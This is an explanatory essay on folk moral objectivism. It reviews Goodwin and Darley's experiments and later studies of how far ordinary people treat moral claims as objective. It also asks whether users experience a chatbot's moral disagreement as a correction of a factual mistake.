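# Folk moral objectivism and whether AI moral claims feel like factual corrections

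## The question and the ideas it needs

Folk moral objectivism is the degree to which people without training in philosophy treat moral claims as objective, meaning true or false regardless of what any person or group thinks. Psychologists began studying it seriously after 2008, when Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley published experiments in which people treated some moral beliefs much as they treat facts and others more like opinions. The subject now has practical importance because some people take moral questions to chatbots. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026. When a chatbot's answer contradicts a user's moral belief, the user may take it as another opinion or may conclude that their belief was mistaken.

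Suppose a user states three beliefs to a chatbot, and the chatbot contradicts each one. The user thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the chatbot replies that the capital is Canberra. The user sees nothing wrong with robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, and the chatbot replies that it is wrong. The user thinks assisted dying, in which a doctor helps a terminally ill patient to die, is never permissible, and the chatbot replies that it is permissible. Which of these replies would the user take as a correction?

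The Canberra reply is clearly a correction, because the user can check an atlas and see the mistake. With assisted dying, many users would probably say that the chatbot had taken a side. The bank robbery is harder to classify. Hardly anyone would call its wrongness the chatbot's opinion, but the user has no comparable way to check it. This example is a real test item from Goodwin and Darley's 2008 materials, quoted in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019).

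Here, an experience of correction is a user's sense of having discovered that they were mistaken, rather than of having been talked into a new view. Either way the user ends up with a new belief, so a record of who changed their mind would not show which had happened. People can also gain a new belief without being corrected. Someone who had no idea what the capital of Australia was, and learns it from a chatbot, had no mistake to discover.

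In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, David Enoch asks readers to notice what disagreement feels like from the inside. Arguing over whether bitter chocolate is better than milk chocolate feels like stating a preference and perhaps nudging the other person towards it, while arguing over whether human activity contributes to global warming feels like trying to find a truth that doesn't depend on what either person thinks. Enoch reports that disagreement about abortion feels to him exactly like the argument about global warming, and he predicts that his readers will find the same. If he is right, the assisted-dying reply should seem to the user like a claim about how things are, and giving way to it could well feel like being corrected.

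But Enoch is relying on introspection, and he grants that he cannot answer the question for anyone else. He is also describing the experience of disagreeing, which differs from the experience of discovering that one was wrong. A person can be sure that a disputed question has a right answer, lose the argument, and conclude only that the other side was quicker at arguing. No study seems to have measured both a user's objectivism and that user's experience of being corrected by an AI. Zheng and colleagues come closest, measuring belief in moral objectivity and how often people seek moral advice from chatbots.

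### What a moral claim might be

Whether the chatbot had any mistake to correct depends on what kind of claim "assisted dying is permissible" is. That question belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. Choosing between particular moral claims is a matter for ordinary moral argument.

Moral objectivism is the view that a moral claim is true or false independently of what any person or group thinks. Richard Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, explains objectivity with a diamond priced at $1,000. The diamond would still consist of carbon if everyone thought otherwise, but it would be worth more if everyone thought it was. Objectivists hold that the bank robbery's wrongness is like the diamond's composition in this respect. Enoch asks what would be true if people thought or acted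 differently. If everyone wore top hats and thought them smart, top hats would not be out of fashion. But he argues that discrimination against women would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it, and that everyone would have been failing to see this.

Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a person or a culture. In the version Chris Gowans describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), "Polygamy is morally wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another, but it is not true or false independently of anyone's standards. Two people from different societies can therefore seem to contradict each other without either being mistaken. The version based on an individual's own standards is usually called subjectivism.

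Expressivism holds that moral statements express attitudes, such as disapproval, and don't describe anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* recounts the best-known early version, in which the British philosopher A. J. Ayer held that saying "Lying is wrong" is much the same as saying "Lying!!" in a tone of moral disapproval. Expressivism is easily confused with subjectivism because attitudes are central to both. Goodwin and Darley (2009), in *The Perceived Objectivity of Ethical Beliefs*, explain the difference using the example of someone who is jabbed sharply in the body. If the person says "that hurts", they report a feeling, and the report is true or false. If they say "ouch", they express the feeling without reporting anything. Subjectivists think moral statements are like "that hurts", whereas early expressivists thought they were like "ouch".

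Expressivists have trouble explaining why people talk about morality differently from the way they say "ouch". People say that it is true that stealing is wrong, that they used to be mistaken about it, and that *if* stealing is wrong then so is getting one's little brother to steal. Quasi-realism, a programme Simon Blackburn began in the 1980s, is the attempt to explain talk of moral truth and error while keeping expressivism. An objectivist takes the sentence "Cruelty would be wrong even if we all approved of it" as a claim about a fact that does not depend on us. A quasi-realist can also say it sincerely, to express disapproval of cruelty that extends to the imagined world in which everybody approves of it. Critics ask what still distinguishes quasi-realists from objectivists once quasi-realists can justifiably say everything objectivists say, and Joyce treats this as one of the main challenges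 to the programme. Whether or not quasi-realism succeeds, a user who says "I was wrong about assisted dying" has not thereby shown a belief in objective moral facts.

The usual list also includes error theory, the view that moral claims are meant to state facts but never do, because there are no moral facts. What it would mean for a chatbot to correct someone differs between these views.

### Scope, certainty and impartiality

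People often use "objective" for ideas that are related to objectivism but distinct from it, such as universalism, the view that a moral rule applies to everyone. As Goodwin and Darley use the terms, universalism concerns whom a moral claim holds for, while objectivism concerns what makes it true. A universal rule can still require different things of people in different circumstances, as long as it requires the same of anyone in the same circumstances.

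Whether a moral rule is objective is a separate question from whether it applies to everyone. Someone might believe that members of different castes have different duties, regardless of what anyone thinks about it. That person is an objectivist about rules that do not apply to everyone. Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Objectivity and Moral Relativism*, compares this to tallness. The same man can be tall for a man and short for a professional basketball player, and neither fact depends on anyone's opinion. Now suppose that "good" meant "Caesar approves of it". The same standard would then apply to every speaker, but it would depend entirely on Caesar's attitudes.

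Not all philosophers define objectivism this way. Gowans, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it partly by universal truth, so the believer in caste duties would not count as an objectivist. For a question about correction, it is more useful to require only that moral truth not depend on anyone's view. If a user denies that assisted dying is permissible for a particular patient, and whether it is permissible does not depend on anyone's view, then the user can be mistaken, whether or not the same answer holds for patients in every society.

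How certain people are of a claim also differs from how objective they think it is. Someone can be certain that they dislike spinach without thinking that people who like it are mistaken. The same person may have no idea how many people live in Canberra but never doubt that there is a number. Moral beliefs can follow the same pattern, and many people are torn about assisted dying because they think there is a right answer and cannot tell what it is. Goodwin and Darley therefore argue that asking people how strongly they agree with a moral claim cannot capture how objective they think it is. Both certainty and perceived objectivity could affect what happens when the chatbot disagrees. A user who is sure of their view may never give it up, however objective they think the matter is. If they hold the view loosely and think the matter one of taste, they may give it up easily without thinking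 they had been mistaken.

People can also judge whether an adviser is objective. The philosopher Stephen John, in *Objectivity in Science*, points out that we may want a judge to be objective in the sense of impartial, whereas we want the methods for weighing medical evidence to be objective because otherwise we doubt that they will tell us which drugs work. Heather Douglas (2004), in *The irreducible complexity of objectivity*, distinguishes eight senses of the word and argues that none strictly reduces to another. With chatbots, two senses need separate names. *Claim objectivity* is how far a person thinks a claim has an answer that does not depend on anyone's view. *Source objectivity* is how far a person thinks an adviser is impartial and unbiased.

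A high or low opinion of an adviser does not show whether the question has a correct answer. My neighbour can value an impartial opinion on whether to paint the kitchen blue or green, from a friend who will never have to look at it, without believing that kitchens have a correct colour. A man selling a used car is not impartial about its mileage, but the mileage is still a matter of fact.

People who praise a chatbot as unbiased may or may not think that moral questions have objective answers. One user told *The New York Times* in 2023 that a chatbot's replies were "based on analysis and data, not human emotions", a comment that reappears in The Star's *Seeking a sounding board?* (2026), an article about people who ask chatbots for help with their relationships. The user was praising the source, and we can't tell from the comment whether they thought that "who was in the right?", asked after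 a quarrel, has an answer independent of anyone's view. One person might accept the assisted-dying reply much as they would a neutral referee's ruling, because a chatbot has no religion and no dying parent, while another might accept it as a report of a moral fact. The ruling could well come to feel like a report of a fact if people move from "it has no stake in this" to "it is just telling me how things are", but that is a guess about psychology and would need its own evidence.

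### An empirical question and a normative one

It is an empirical question whether a user who takes a moral claim to be objective experiences a chatbot's disagreement as the correction of a mistake. To answer it, researchers need to measure both the belief and the experience in the same people. Measurement alone will not answer the normative question of whether this experience makes the chatbot's influence legitimate or hides what kind of influence it is. Roughly, influence is legitimate if it works through something the user could endorse after seeing how it worked, such as a reason they have weighed or well-founded trust in a knowledgeable source.

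There are arguments on both sides of the normative question. If assisted dying really is permissible, and the reply helped the user see why, then the feeling of being corrected is accurate and nothing underhand has happened. The worry is that this feeling suits cases like Canberra, where nobody minds taking an answer on trust. Many people are uneasy about moral deference, which means accepting a moral claim because of who or what says it and not because of the reasons given. Joyce notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that we happily defer to experts about plate tectonics but are markedly uncomfortable deferring to them about morality. A user who treats the assisted-dying reply like the Canberra reply may lose that unease, and with it the habit of asking what the other side would say.

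Finding out how users feel would not settle this. Suppose a user rightly believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a faulty chatbot tells them it is Melbourne. If they believe the chatbot, they will have the full experience of being corrected but be worse informed than before. Another user might read an argument for assisted dying, think it over for a week and change their mind, and describe this as coming round to a different view. They would not have felt corrected, and it is hard to see what was wrong with the influence.

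Answering the normative question does not settle the empirical one either. Someone could soundly argue that chatbots ought to mark disputed moral claims as disputed without knowing how many users currently take them for settled facts. The empirical answer does affect how much is at stake, because if hardly anyone experiences a moral reply as a correction, the worry about moral claims being disguised as facts applies to very few people.

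Whether most people believe that morality is objective is disputed, but even if they do, this is weak support for concluding that it probably is objective, that a chatbot can therefore correct moral mistakes, and that users who feel corrected are probably right. Enoch, who is an objectivist, draws a comparison with religion. Many believers think that the doctrines of their faith would be true even if everyone stopped believing them, but this does not show that the doctrines are true. He says his tests establish only that moral talk "aspires to objectivity". Joyce draws a comparison with physics. Many people have the intuition that a ball shot out of a curved tube will keep curving, but the ball goes straight, and nobody treats the intuition as evidence against Newton.

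Some philosophers do give popular belief a more modest role. David Brink, for example, holds that we should start from objectivism and abandon it only if there are good arguments against it. Pölzler and Wright call this the presumptive argument and think it is shaky. In one version, the best explanation of why people lean towards objectivism is that it is true. But another possible explanation is that ancestors who regarded their obligations as objective were more likely to meet them, cooperated better and left more descendants. This could have happened even if no obligation was objective. Common intuitions may not all favour objectivism either, since people's reluctance to defer to moral experts seems odd if morality is a body of facts that some people know better than others. Equally, if surveys found that nearly everyone was a relativist, that would not show that objectivism is false.

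The last step of the shortcut is no better. As Joyce observes, if objective facts are those that do not depend on our mental activity, they are the facts that we can all be mistaken about. If the permissibility of assisted dying is such a fact, the user and the chatbot can each be wrong about it.

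## How Goodwin and Darley measured the objectivity of moral beliefs

A user's reaction to a chatbot's moral claims depends on what the user takes moral claims to be, whether or not the user is right. Psychologists can't learn much about this by asking people directly whether morality is objective, because people use "objective" to mean several different things. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, thought they would never know how each person had understood such an ambiguous question, so they asked people about disagreement instead.

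Goodwin and Darley based their method on a test from philosophy. Suppose someone believes a claim and learns that another person denies it. They are an objectivist about that claim if they think at least one of the two must be mistaken, and a subjectivist if they think neither has to be. The test applies to one claim at a time, so the same person can be an objectivist about robbery and a subjectivist about abortion.

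### Two questions about each belief

In Experiment 1, fifty Princeton undergraduates read 26 statements about facts ("Boston is further north than Los Angeles"), ethics (robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad), social conventions (wearing pyjamas to a seminar is wrong behaviour) and taste (Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton). They rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 6 and marked it as true, false, or "an opinion or attitude".

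The students then worked on an unrelated task while the experimenter picked out five statements that each student had strongly agreed or disagreed with. Two were ethical, and one came from each of the other three kinds. The experimenter copied the five by hand onto a new sheet and told the student that someone tested earlier sharply disagreed with them about every one. The experimenter then asked what the student concluded from the disagreement. Students could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was mistaken, that they themselves might be mistaken and the other person right, or something else, which they had to explain. The experimenter asked for their private view, not what they would be willing to say to the other person.

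Pölzler and Wright call the first question a truth-aptness measure and the second a disagreement measure. A statement is truth-apt if it can be true or false, like "that hurts" but unlike "ouch". In a truth-aptness measure, participants say whether a statement is true, false or an opinion, or whether it can have a correct answer. In a disagreement measure, they say whether at least one of two people who disagree must be mistaken. A truth-aptness measure cannot identify objectivists by itself, because subjectivists also think that moral statements can be true. Subjectivists think these statements report attitudes, so they could mark the robbery statement as true and still hold that a person with different attitudes was not mistaken in rejecting it.

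The disagreement question only works if both people have the same situation in mind, because otherwise they have not really disagreed. One early statement condemned opening gunfire on a crowded city street, and a student suggested that the other person might have pictured police officers trying to catch a criminal. Goodwin and Darley had tried to prevent this by telling everyone to read the statements normally and add no assumptions. They also asked students where each disagreement came from, and they dropped seven answers in which the student either thought the other person had different circumstances in mind or wanted more information. Halfway through the experiment, they replaced the gunfire statement with the one about the bank robbery.

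### Scoring one participant

Anna, an invented student, gives a 6 to the statement that the bank robbery was wrong, marks the statement as true, and later says that the person who disagrees with her is surely mistaken. Her last two answers are objectivist, so she scores 3, the top of the scale, which Goodwin and Darley call fully objective. She also gives a 5 to the statement that abortion before the third month of pregnancy is morally permissible. But she marks that statement as an opinion and, when she learns that someone disagrees, says that possibly neither of them is mistaken, so she scores 1 on it.

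| | Someone is mistaken | Neither need be mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| **True or false** | 3 | 2 |
| **Opinion** | 2 | 1 |

Anna could get a 2 on abortion in two ways. She might call the statement true but think that nobody need be mistaken, which is the subjectivist's position. Or she might call it an opinion but say that the other person is surely mistaken. Goodwin and Darley found the second combination harder to make sense of, and suggested that people who chose it might be wavering or confused. We can't tell from a score of 2 alone which combination a student chose.

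The student with the abortion score is invented because no real student received one in the first two experiments. For the disagreement stage, the experimenter chose statements that kept strength of agreement as constant as possible, and abortion was never among them. In Experiment 1, 84% of the students faced disagreement about cheating on a lifeguard exam and 60% about the robbery. In Experiment 2, the figures were 97% and 89%. The average scores for ethics are therefore mostly based on acts that hardly anyone defends.

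### What the students answered

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 71 Princeton undergraduates and five students from Princeton's theological seminary. Instead of "true, false or opinion", it asked, "can there be a correct answer as to whether this statement is true?" The disagreement question stayed the same. These are the average scores on the three-point scale:

| Kind of statement | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
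|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

In Experiment 1, each kind of statement scored significantly higher than the one below it. Of the 100 answers about ethics, 50 were fully objective, 28 scored 2 and 11 scored 1. The other 11 had no score because the student chose "other". In Experiment 2, 107 of the 152 answers about ethics (70%) were fully objective, and ethics no longer scored significantly below fact.

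The choice of fact may partly explain that tie. Most students in Experiment 2 faced disagreement about human evolution, which is more controversial than the location of Boston. They averaged 2.64, while those still given the Boston item averaged 2.87. But *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (Sackris and Beebe, 2016) reports two further studies in which the broader pattern held. People attributed almost as much objectivity to ethical statements as to physical facts, and much more than to matters of taste.

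The averages hide very large differences between statements, which show up in the first stage, where every student judged every kind of claim:

| Statement (shortened) | Average agreement, Experiment 1 | "True", Experiment 1 | "Can have a correct answer", Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a red light because you are late is wrong | 5.54 | 80% | 86% |
| Humans evolved from earlier primates | 5.28 | 68% | 83% |
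| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad | 5.77 | 61% | 83% |
| Cheating on a lifeguard exam is wrong | 5.72 | 58% | 83% |
| Racial discrimination is wrong | 5.86 | 54% | 79% |
| Giving anonymously to charity is good | 5.42 | 36% | 51% |
| Bill Clinton is a better speaker than George W. Bush | 5.52 | 12% | 26% |
| Helping a dying friend in terrible pain to die is permissible | 4.36 | 8% | 17% |
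| Early abortion is permissible | 4.12 | 2% | 22% |

In Experiment 1, 61% of students called the robbery statement true and 2% called the abortion statement true. Students leaned towards agreeing with the abortion statement, but 92% marked it as an opinion. This is some evidence against Enoch, who expected his readers to find that a disagreement about abortion feels like one about global warming. It doesn't refute him, because calling a view an opinion is different from reporting how an argument about it feels.

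Only 13 of the 50 students in Experiment 1, and 9 of the 76 in Experiment 2, put all eight ethical statements they judged into the same category. The finding that the same person treats some moral issues as objective and others as not is usually called metaethical pluralism. The students may not have regarded abortion as a moral issue, however. Wright and Sarkissian, in *Folk Meta-Ethical Commitments*, describe a study that tested this possibility by letting participants decide for themselves which issues were moral. The participants still treated discrimination and robbery as objective and abortion and assisted suicide as not.

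The red-light statement complicates the main result. Across the whole list, students in Experiment 1 called 55% of the conventions true but only 37% of the ethical statements, which reverses the order of the average scores. The conventions included two traffic rules, which most students thought true. The disagreement stage used milder conventions, such as not wearing pyjamas to a seminar and not calling teachers by their first names. Goodwin and Darley chose these as typical conventions, and they grant that they tested a small range of beliefs and that counterexamples would be easy to find. Their finding that people treat ethics as more objective than convention is well supported when bank robbery is compared with wearing pyjamas, but the first-stage answers about abortion and red lights point the other way. Pölzler (2016), in *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, stresses that 62% of the first-stage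 answers about ethics in Experiment 1 were "opinion", and that 47% in Experiment 2 denied that there could be a correct answer.

All the participants were students at one university. In their later review, Goodwin and Darley acknowledge this limitation but guess that a broader Western sample would be more objectivist, because fewer people in it would have encountered sceptical arguments about morality and religion.

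### Religion and other predictors

At the end of the first two experiments, students ticked the reasons they thought supported their moral beliefs. The options were that a supreme being ordained them, that every good person on earth holds them, that a society could not survive without them, and that their truth is self-evident. Goodwin and Darley expected every option except the one about society to correlate with objectivism, since usefulness to society doesn't make a belief true.

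They were half right. Students who cited a supreme being or the agreement of all good people were more objectivist in both experiments. Citing the survival of society was more weakly related to objectivism, and citing self-evidence made no reliable difference. Students who ticked more of the three options other than self-evidence scored higher. Their average for ethics rose from 1.5 among those who ticked none to 2.81 among those who ticked all three in Experiment 1, and from 1.83 to 2.94 in Experiment 2. The four options together accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between people.

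Goodwin and Darley also asked participants whether there could be right and wrong acts without God. Across the two experiments combined, the 84 people who had not cited a supreme being had an average score of 2.43. Another 27 had cited one but thought right and wrong possible without God, and they averaged 2.65. The remaining 12 had cited one and either denied that there could be right and wrong without God or were unsure. They averaged 2.95, almost the maximum, though the group was small. The first group also scored high, so people evidently don't need a religious view of ethics to think that a defender of bank robbery is mistaken.

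Religious people might differ from others in their politics, or simply in believing in God, so Goodwin and Darley designed Experiment 3 to separate these factors. In a web survey, 247 Princeton students read three short stories, in which John gives a tenth of his income to charity instead of spending it on holidays, Megan gives the police a false alibi for a friend she believes is innocent of murder, and Eve has an abortion because she cannot afford a child. The students judged each act, then rated how far there could be a correct answer and how far someone who disagreed with them would be mistaken.

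Basing morality on God was the only factor related to objectivism in all three stories, though in John's story the relation fell just short of statistical significance. Belief in God was separately related to objectivism only in the abortion story, and political attitudes did not correlate with objectivism. The relations with religious grounding were weak, with standardised coefficients between .12 and .21, where 0 would mean no relation. Students' scores on the three stories also correlated only weakly with each other, so a student's objectivism about Megan's alibi only weakly predicts their objectivism about Eve's abortion.

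None of this shows that religion causes objectivism. Goodwin and Darley acknowledge that a third factor could cause both, and that thinking about moral disagreement might have led students to endorse particular foundations for their ethics. In Experiment 3, half of the students answered the questions about religion before reading the stories, and answering them first had no detectable effect on how objectivist they were.

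### Objectivity or certainty

Students might have marked "true" when they felt sure and "opinion" when they felt less sure. Their answers would then have been a second measure of confidence rather than a measure of objectivism. Goodwin and Darley took this possibility seriously because students in Experiment 1 tended to be more objectivist about the ethical statements they agreed with more strongly. The correlation was .33, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

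Their main reply was that people can agree strongly with a statement about taste without treating it as objective. Students agreed almost equally that driving through a red light is wrong (5.54) and that Clinton is a better speaker than Bush (5.52), yet 80% called the first statement true and only 12% the second. If "true" had just meant "I'm sure", the two percentages should have been close. Students also agreed more strongly that racial discrimination is wrong than that driving through a red light is, but fewer of them called the statement about discrimination true.

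Goodwin and Darley also adjusted the objectivity scores statistically for strength of agreement. In Experiment 1, ethics still scored below fact and above taste, but it no longer scored significantly higher than convention. In Experiment 2, the adjustment changed none of the comparisons.

They also replied by changing the question in Experiment 2. The new question asked whether a statement *can have* a correct answer, which is plainly about the statement, and a student can say yes without knowing the answer. The new wording also made the split answers easier to understand. In Experiment 1, 17 of the 28 answers that scored 2 puzzlingly combined "opinion" with "surely mistaken". In Experiment 2, only 4 of 16 did, and the other 12 fitted subjectivism.

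However, the rewording did not remove the link with certainty. Within ethics, the correlation between agreement and objectivism was higher in Experiment 2, at .53. If confidence had been affecting scores through the word "true", we would expect the correlation to have fallen. Confidence may have affected scores through the disagreement question, which had not changed. Beebe (2015) observes in *The Empirical Study of Folk Metaethics* that saying someone is "surely" mistaken expresses confidence. The link may also be real, with people becoming more objectivist about a moral belief as they hold it more strongly, which is how Goodwin and Darley interpret it. Their replies show that students were reporting more than certainty, but not how much of an individual's score is certainty.

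Adding the two answers together makes sense only if both measure much the same thing. In Goodwin and Darley's data, both answers pointed the same way in 61 of the 89 scored ethical responses in Experiment 1, and in 128 of 144 in Experiment 2. Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo, in *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, gave adapted versions of both questions to 384 American adults, asking about slavery, women's suffrage and same-sex marriage, and found a correlation of .27 between the answers. They suggest that the disagreement question may roughly identify relativists, while the "true, false or opinion" question may identify people who think that moral claims are not the kind of thing that can be true. Because they changed the wording and the answer scales, the low correlation can't be assumed to apply to the original study, but it is a reason to look at the two answers separately where a paper reports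 them that way.

### Who is mistaken

The philosophical test requires only that *someone* be mistaken. A student who answered "I may be mistaken, and the other person may be right" would pass it just as well as one who blamed the other person, and a footnote in the 2008 paper counts that answer as objectivist. (Later accounts differ. Pölzler and Wright's review lists it as a subjectivist answer, and Beebe lists it as an intermediate one.)

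When students gave fully objective answers about ethics, meaning they thought that there was a truth of the matter and that somebody had missed it, they almost always said that the other person was surely mistaken. They did so in 49 of 50 such answers in Experiment 1 and in all 107 in Experiment 2.

Goodwin and Darley quote a student who explained the disagreement over robbery by writing that the other person "obviously has no values" and doesn't respect what belongs to other people. Students who gave more subjectivist answers were more likely to look for a difference in values that might explain the disagreement.

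This matters for chatbots because people must see the mistake as their own to feel corrected. The study doesn't show that objectivists can't do this, because it gave the students little reason to try. They were mostly defending the view that it is wrong to rob banks or to cheat on a lifeguard exam, against a stranger who offered no argument. The answer options were also unbalanced, and none quite fit a student who thought the other person was probably, but not surely, wrong.

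Later versions of the task often avoid the problem by leaving the participant out. *Implicit Metaethical Intuitions* describes two people who disagree about whether there is a moral duty to help the needy, and asks whether one is correct and the other incorrect, both are correct, or neither is correct or incorrect. This tests more cleanly whether someone thinks the question has a single right answer, though it cannot show whether they would ever admit to getting it wrong themselves.

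Beliefs that people hold loosely would be a better place to look. Goodwin and Darley's first two experiments could not examine these, because the experimenter skipped any statement that a student had rated 3 or 4, and people are presumably most willing to say they might be mistaken about those.

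## Whether the experiments show that people are objectivists

Goodwin and Darley concluded that people see "a strong objective component" in their core ethical beliefs, and some philosophers took the study as evidence that ordinary people are objectivists. But the average scores covered only statements on which a student held a strong view. This probably raised the averages, since students tended to be more objectivist about the moral statements they felt strongly about. Pölzler makes the more basic objection that someone who isn't an objectivist could have given many of the answers that counted as objectivist.

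### What an objectivist answer leaves open

A Princeton student who is a cultural relativist might think that robbing a bank is wrong because American society condemns it. If she learns that another participant sees nothing wrong with it, she should answer that the other person is surely mistaken, because they both belong to that society. Her answer would count as objectivist even though she thinks morality depends entirely on what people think.

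In about 70% of the answers at the disagreement stage, participants said that one side was right and the other wrong. Pölzler points out that cultural relativists could have given any of these answers. The answers mainly rule out the view that each person's own opinion makes a moral claim true for that person, which he thinks few people would find plausible anyway.

Researchers can separate objectivists from cultural relativists by asking about a disagreement between people from different cultures. The philosopher Shaun Nichols did this in 2004, in experiments that Pölzler also reanalyses. In one, John and Fred belong to different cultures and disagree about whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it. Each says that everyone he knows agrees with him. A cultural relativist has no reason to say that either is wrong. Across five experiments, between 22% and 42.5% of participants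 chose the relativist answer, even though Nichols had excluded people who thought that physical facts were relative too. Most participants gave the objectivist answer, which gives folk objectivism some support, but about a third rejected objectivism even though the cases were chosen to be easy to condemn.

Participants may also answer a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. Goodwin and Darley's students had explained the disagreements, and the researchers dropped only seven answers on the basis of those explanations. For *Misunderstanding Metaethics* (Bush and Moss, 2020), Bush recoded 100 of the explanations to see how many attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes, such as the other person having different values. About 41% did, 44% attributed it to something else, and 15% were unclear.

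Misreadings of this kind could hide objectivism as well as exaggerate it. Even a student who is a firm objectivist could sensibly answer "possibly neither of us is mistaken" if they think the other person was imagining a different situation. Bush and Moss's result therefore weakens the evidence for both folk relativism and folk objectivism.

Bush and Moss doubt that better-designed questions would solve the problem. They report that philosophy students often fail to grasp the relevant distinctions even after weeks of teaching, whereas survey participants usually get a paragraph or less of explanation. The questions also have everyday readings that come more naturally than the philosophical ones. Someone might say that whether a hand gesture is wrong depends on the culture, and mean only that the gesture is an insult in some places and harmless in others. That person could still believe in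 one objective rule against needless insults. In separate work, Moss argues that surveys cannot detect some of the views people might plausibly hold, and that qualitative methods have several advantages over surveys.

### Explaining the question and offering more answers

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to deal with both problems. They recruited 98 online workers and 74 students at the College of Charleston, and first taught them the difference between making a moral judgement and making a claim about the nature of morality. They then tested participants' understanding and repeated the explanation to those who had not understood. The survey took 45 minutes on average. After they excluded people who had failed attention checks, rushed or copied their explanations from the internet, 117 participants remained.

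Some tasks were about morality in general. For example, participants chose between theories of what moral facts are, and between metaphors in which people discover moral facts, God commands them, or cultures or individuals invent them. Other tasks were about ten specific statements on subjects such as abortion and the death penalty.

The disagreement task had follow-up questions to identify the cultural relativists whom earlier studies had missed. Participants first considered two people from the same culture. Those who said one was right and the other wrong then considered two people from different cultures, each of whom agreed with the majority in their own culture. If participants now said both were right, Pölzler and Wright classified them as cultural relativists. A third version identified people who based morality on God's commands, who were counted as objectivists.

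Participants gave non-objectivist answers 77% of the time on the general tasks and 89% on the specific statements. Half of them did so almost without exception, and nobody was a consistent objectivist. Most commonly, they answered that moral truth depends on individuals or cultures, and many switched between the two. Pölzler and Wright call this pattern "anti-realist pluralism", using "anti-realism" for the denial of objective moral truth.

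They also rescored their data in the older way, counting as an objectivist anyone who said that one of two people from the same culture was wrong. This raised the objectivist share for the specific statements from 11% to 40%. Much of the difference between the early and later results therefore comes from how researchers classify someone who thinks their neighbour is mistaken but a foreigner with the same opinion is not. Even 40% is far below the 70% in Goodwin and Darley's experiments, so the choice of statements, the participants or the teaching probably mattered too.

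There are several reasons to be cautious about the 89% figure. The study had no statements about murder or rape, which people might be especially likely to treat as objective. The researchers also excluded a third of the participants and taught the rest, which may have left an unusually reflective group. They acknowledge these possibilities, and also that most of their tasks offered more non-objectivist answers than objectivist ones. In the task about theories, four of the six options were non-objectivist, so someone choosing at random would pick one 67% of the time, close to the participants' actual rate of 68%. The participants were clearly not choosing at random, since 30% chose a form of expressivism and only 4% chose error theory, but the number of options on each side could still have affected the total.

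Only 2% of answers treated a statement about racial discrimination in hiring as objective, compared with 14% for a statement about abortion, even though earlier studies had found that people treat racial discrimination as far more objective than abortion. The follow-up questions may have uncovered relativism about discrimination that the earlier studies missed. But the statement said that such discrimination is *not* wrong, and disagreements about negative statements are more confusing to judge.

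Participants who get no lesson in metaethics can also give many non-objectivist answers. In a separate experiment by Uttich and colleagues, 96 people answered the original "true, false or opinion" question about slavery, women's suffrage and same-sex marriage, and 56% of their answers were "opinion". Doubt about the issues is unlikely to explain this. In the main experiment, people gave an average rating of 6.70 out of 7 to the statement that the end of slavery was a good thing. But when they rated whether a claim about slavery was best described as true or false (1) or as an opinion (7), the average was 3.71, close to the middle of the scale.

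Answers looked more objectivist when the question was about disagreement. Participants leaned towards agreeing that if two people disagree about slavery, at least one must be wrong (an average of 4.99 out of 7). A researcher who asked only this question could therefore report that people lean towards objectivism about slavery, although the other question showed just a slight lean.

Uttich and colleagues also asked about moral progress, and most participants agreed that there is progress over time concerning slavery (an average of 5.54 out of 7). Belief in progress on particular issues was only weakly related to the disagreement measure (a correlation of .24), and was not reliably related to the "true, false or opinion" measure. We might have expected a stronger link with objectivism, since progress seems to need a standard to measure it against. But people can apparently believe that morality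 has improved without thinking that it has come closer to an objective truth.

### Whether people believe in moral error

A user can discover that they were mistaken about assisted dying only if they think people can be mistaken about it, so belief in moral error is more directly relevant to correction than most of what researchers have measured. *Moral progress, knowledge and error* (Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra, 2022) reports two surveys that asked about this belief. The surveys tested an argument by David Brink and other philosophers, who say that people reveal their objectivism by assuming that moral progress, knowledge and error are possible.

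The researchers noticed a gap in this argument. A relativist can also believe in moral error, because people can misjudge what their own culture believes. They therefore asked what kind of error people had in mind. One of their statements was that helping terminally ill patients end their lives is morally permissible. Participants considered whether a person could give a false answer to this question, at least under unfavourable circumstances, and chose one of three replies:

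- A person can make such an error, in the sense of failing to grasp the objective truth.
- A person can make such an error, but only in the sense of failing to grasp their own or their culture's beliefs.
- It is not possible to make an error about this question.

Only the first reply counted as objectivist. The questions about progress and knowledge had the same structure.

The first survey had 409 online participants after exclusions, nearly all of them American. Of these, 216 answered questions about morality, social conventions, personal preferences and science in general. The other 193 answered questions about 18 specific statements. Nine were moral, on subjects ranging from selling children on the internet to cleaning one's bathroom with the American flag. The scientific statements were that the earth is flat, that Boston is further north than Miami and that the chemical formula for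 water is H2O.

The second survey put nearly the same questions to 99 philosophers and philosophy students, 54 in the general version and 45 in the specific one. These are the percentages of answers that said objective error was possible:

| Subject | Online, in general | Online, specific statements | Philosophers, in general | Philosophers, specific statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 78% | 46% | 87% | 79% |
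| Morality | 45% | 28% | 51% | 30% |
| Social convention | 51% | 28% | 40% | 20% |
| Personal preference | 43% | 23% | 33% | 17% |

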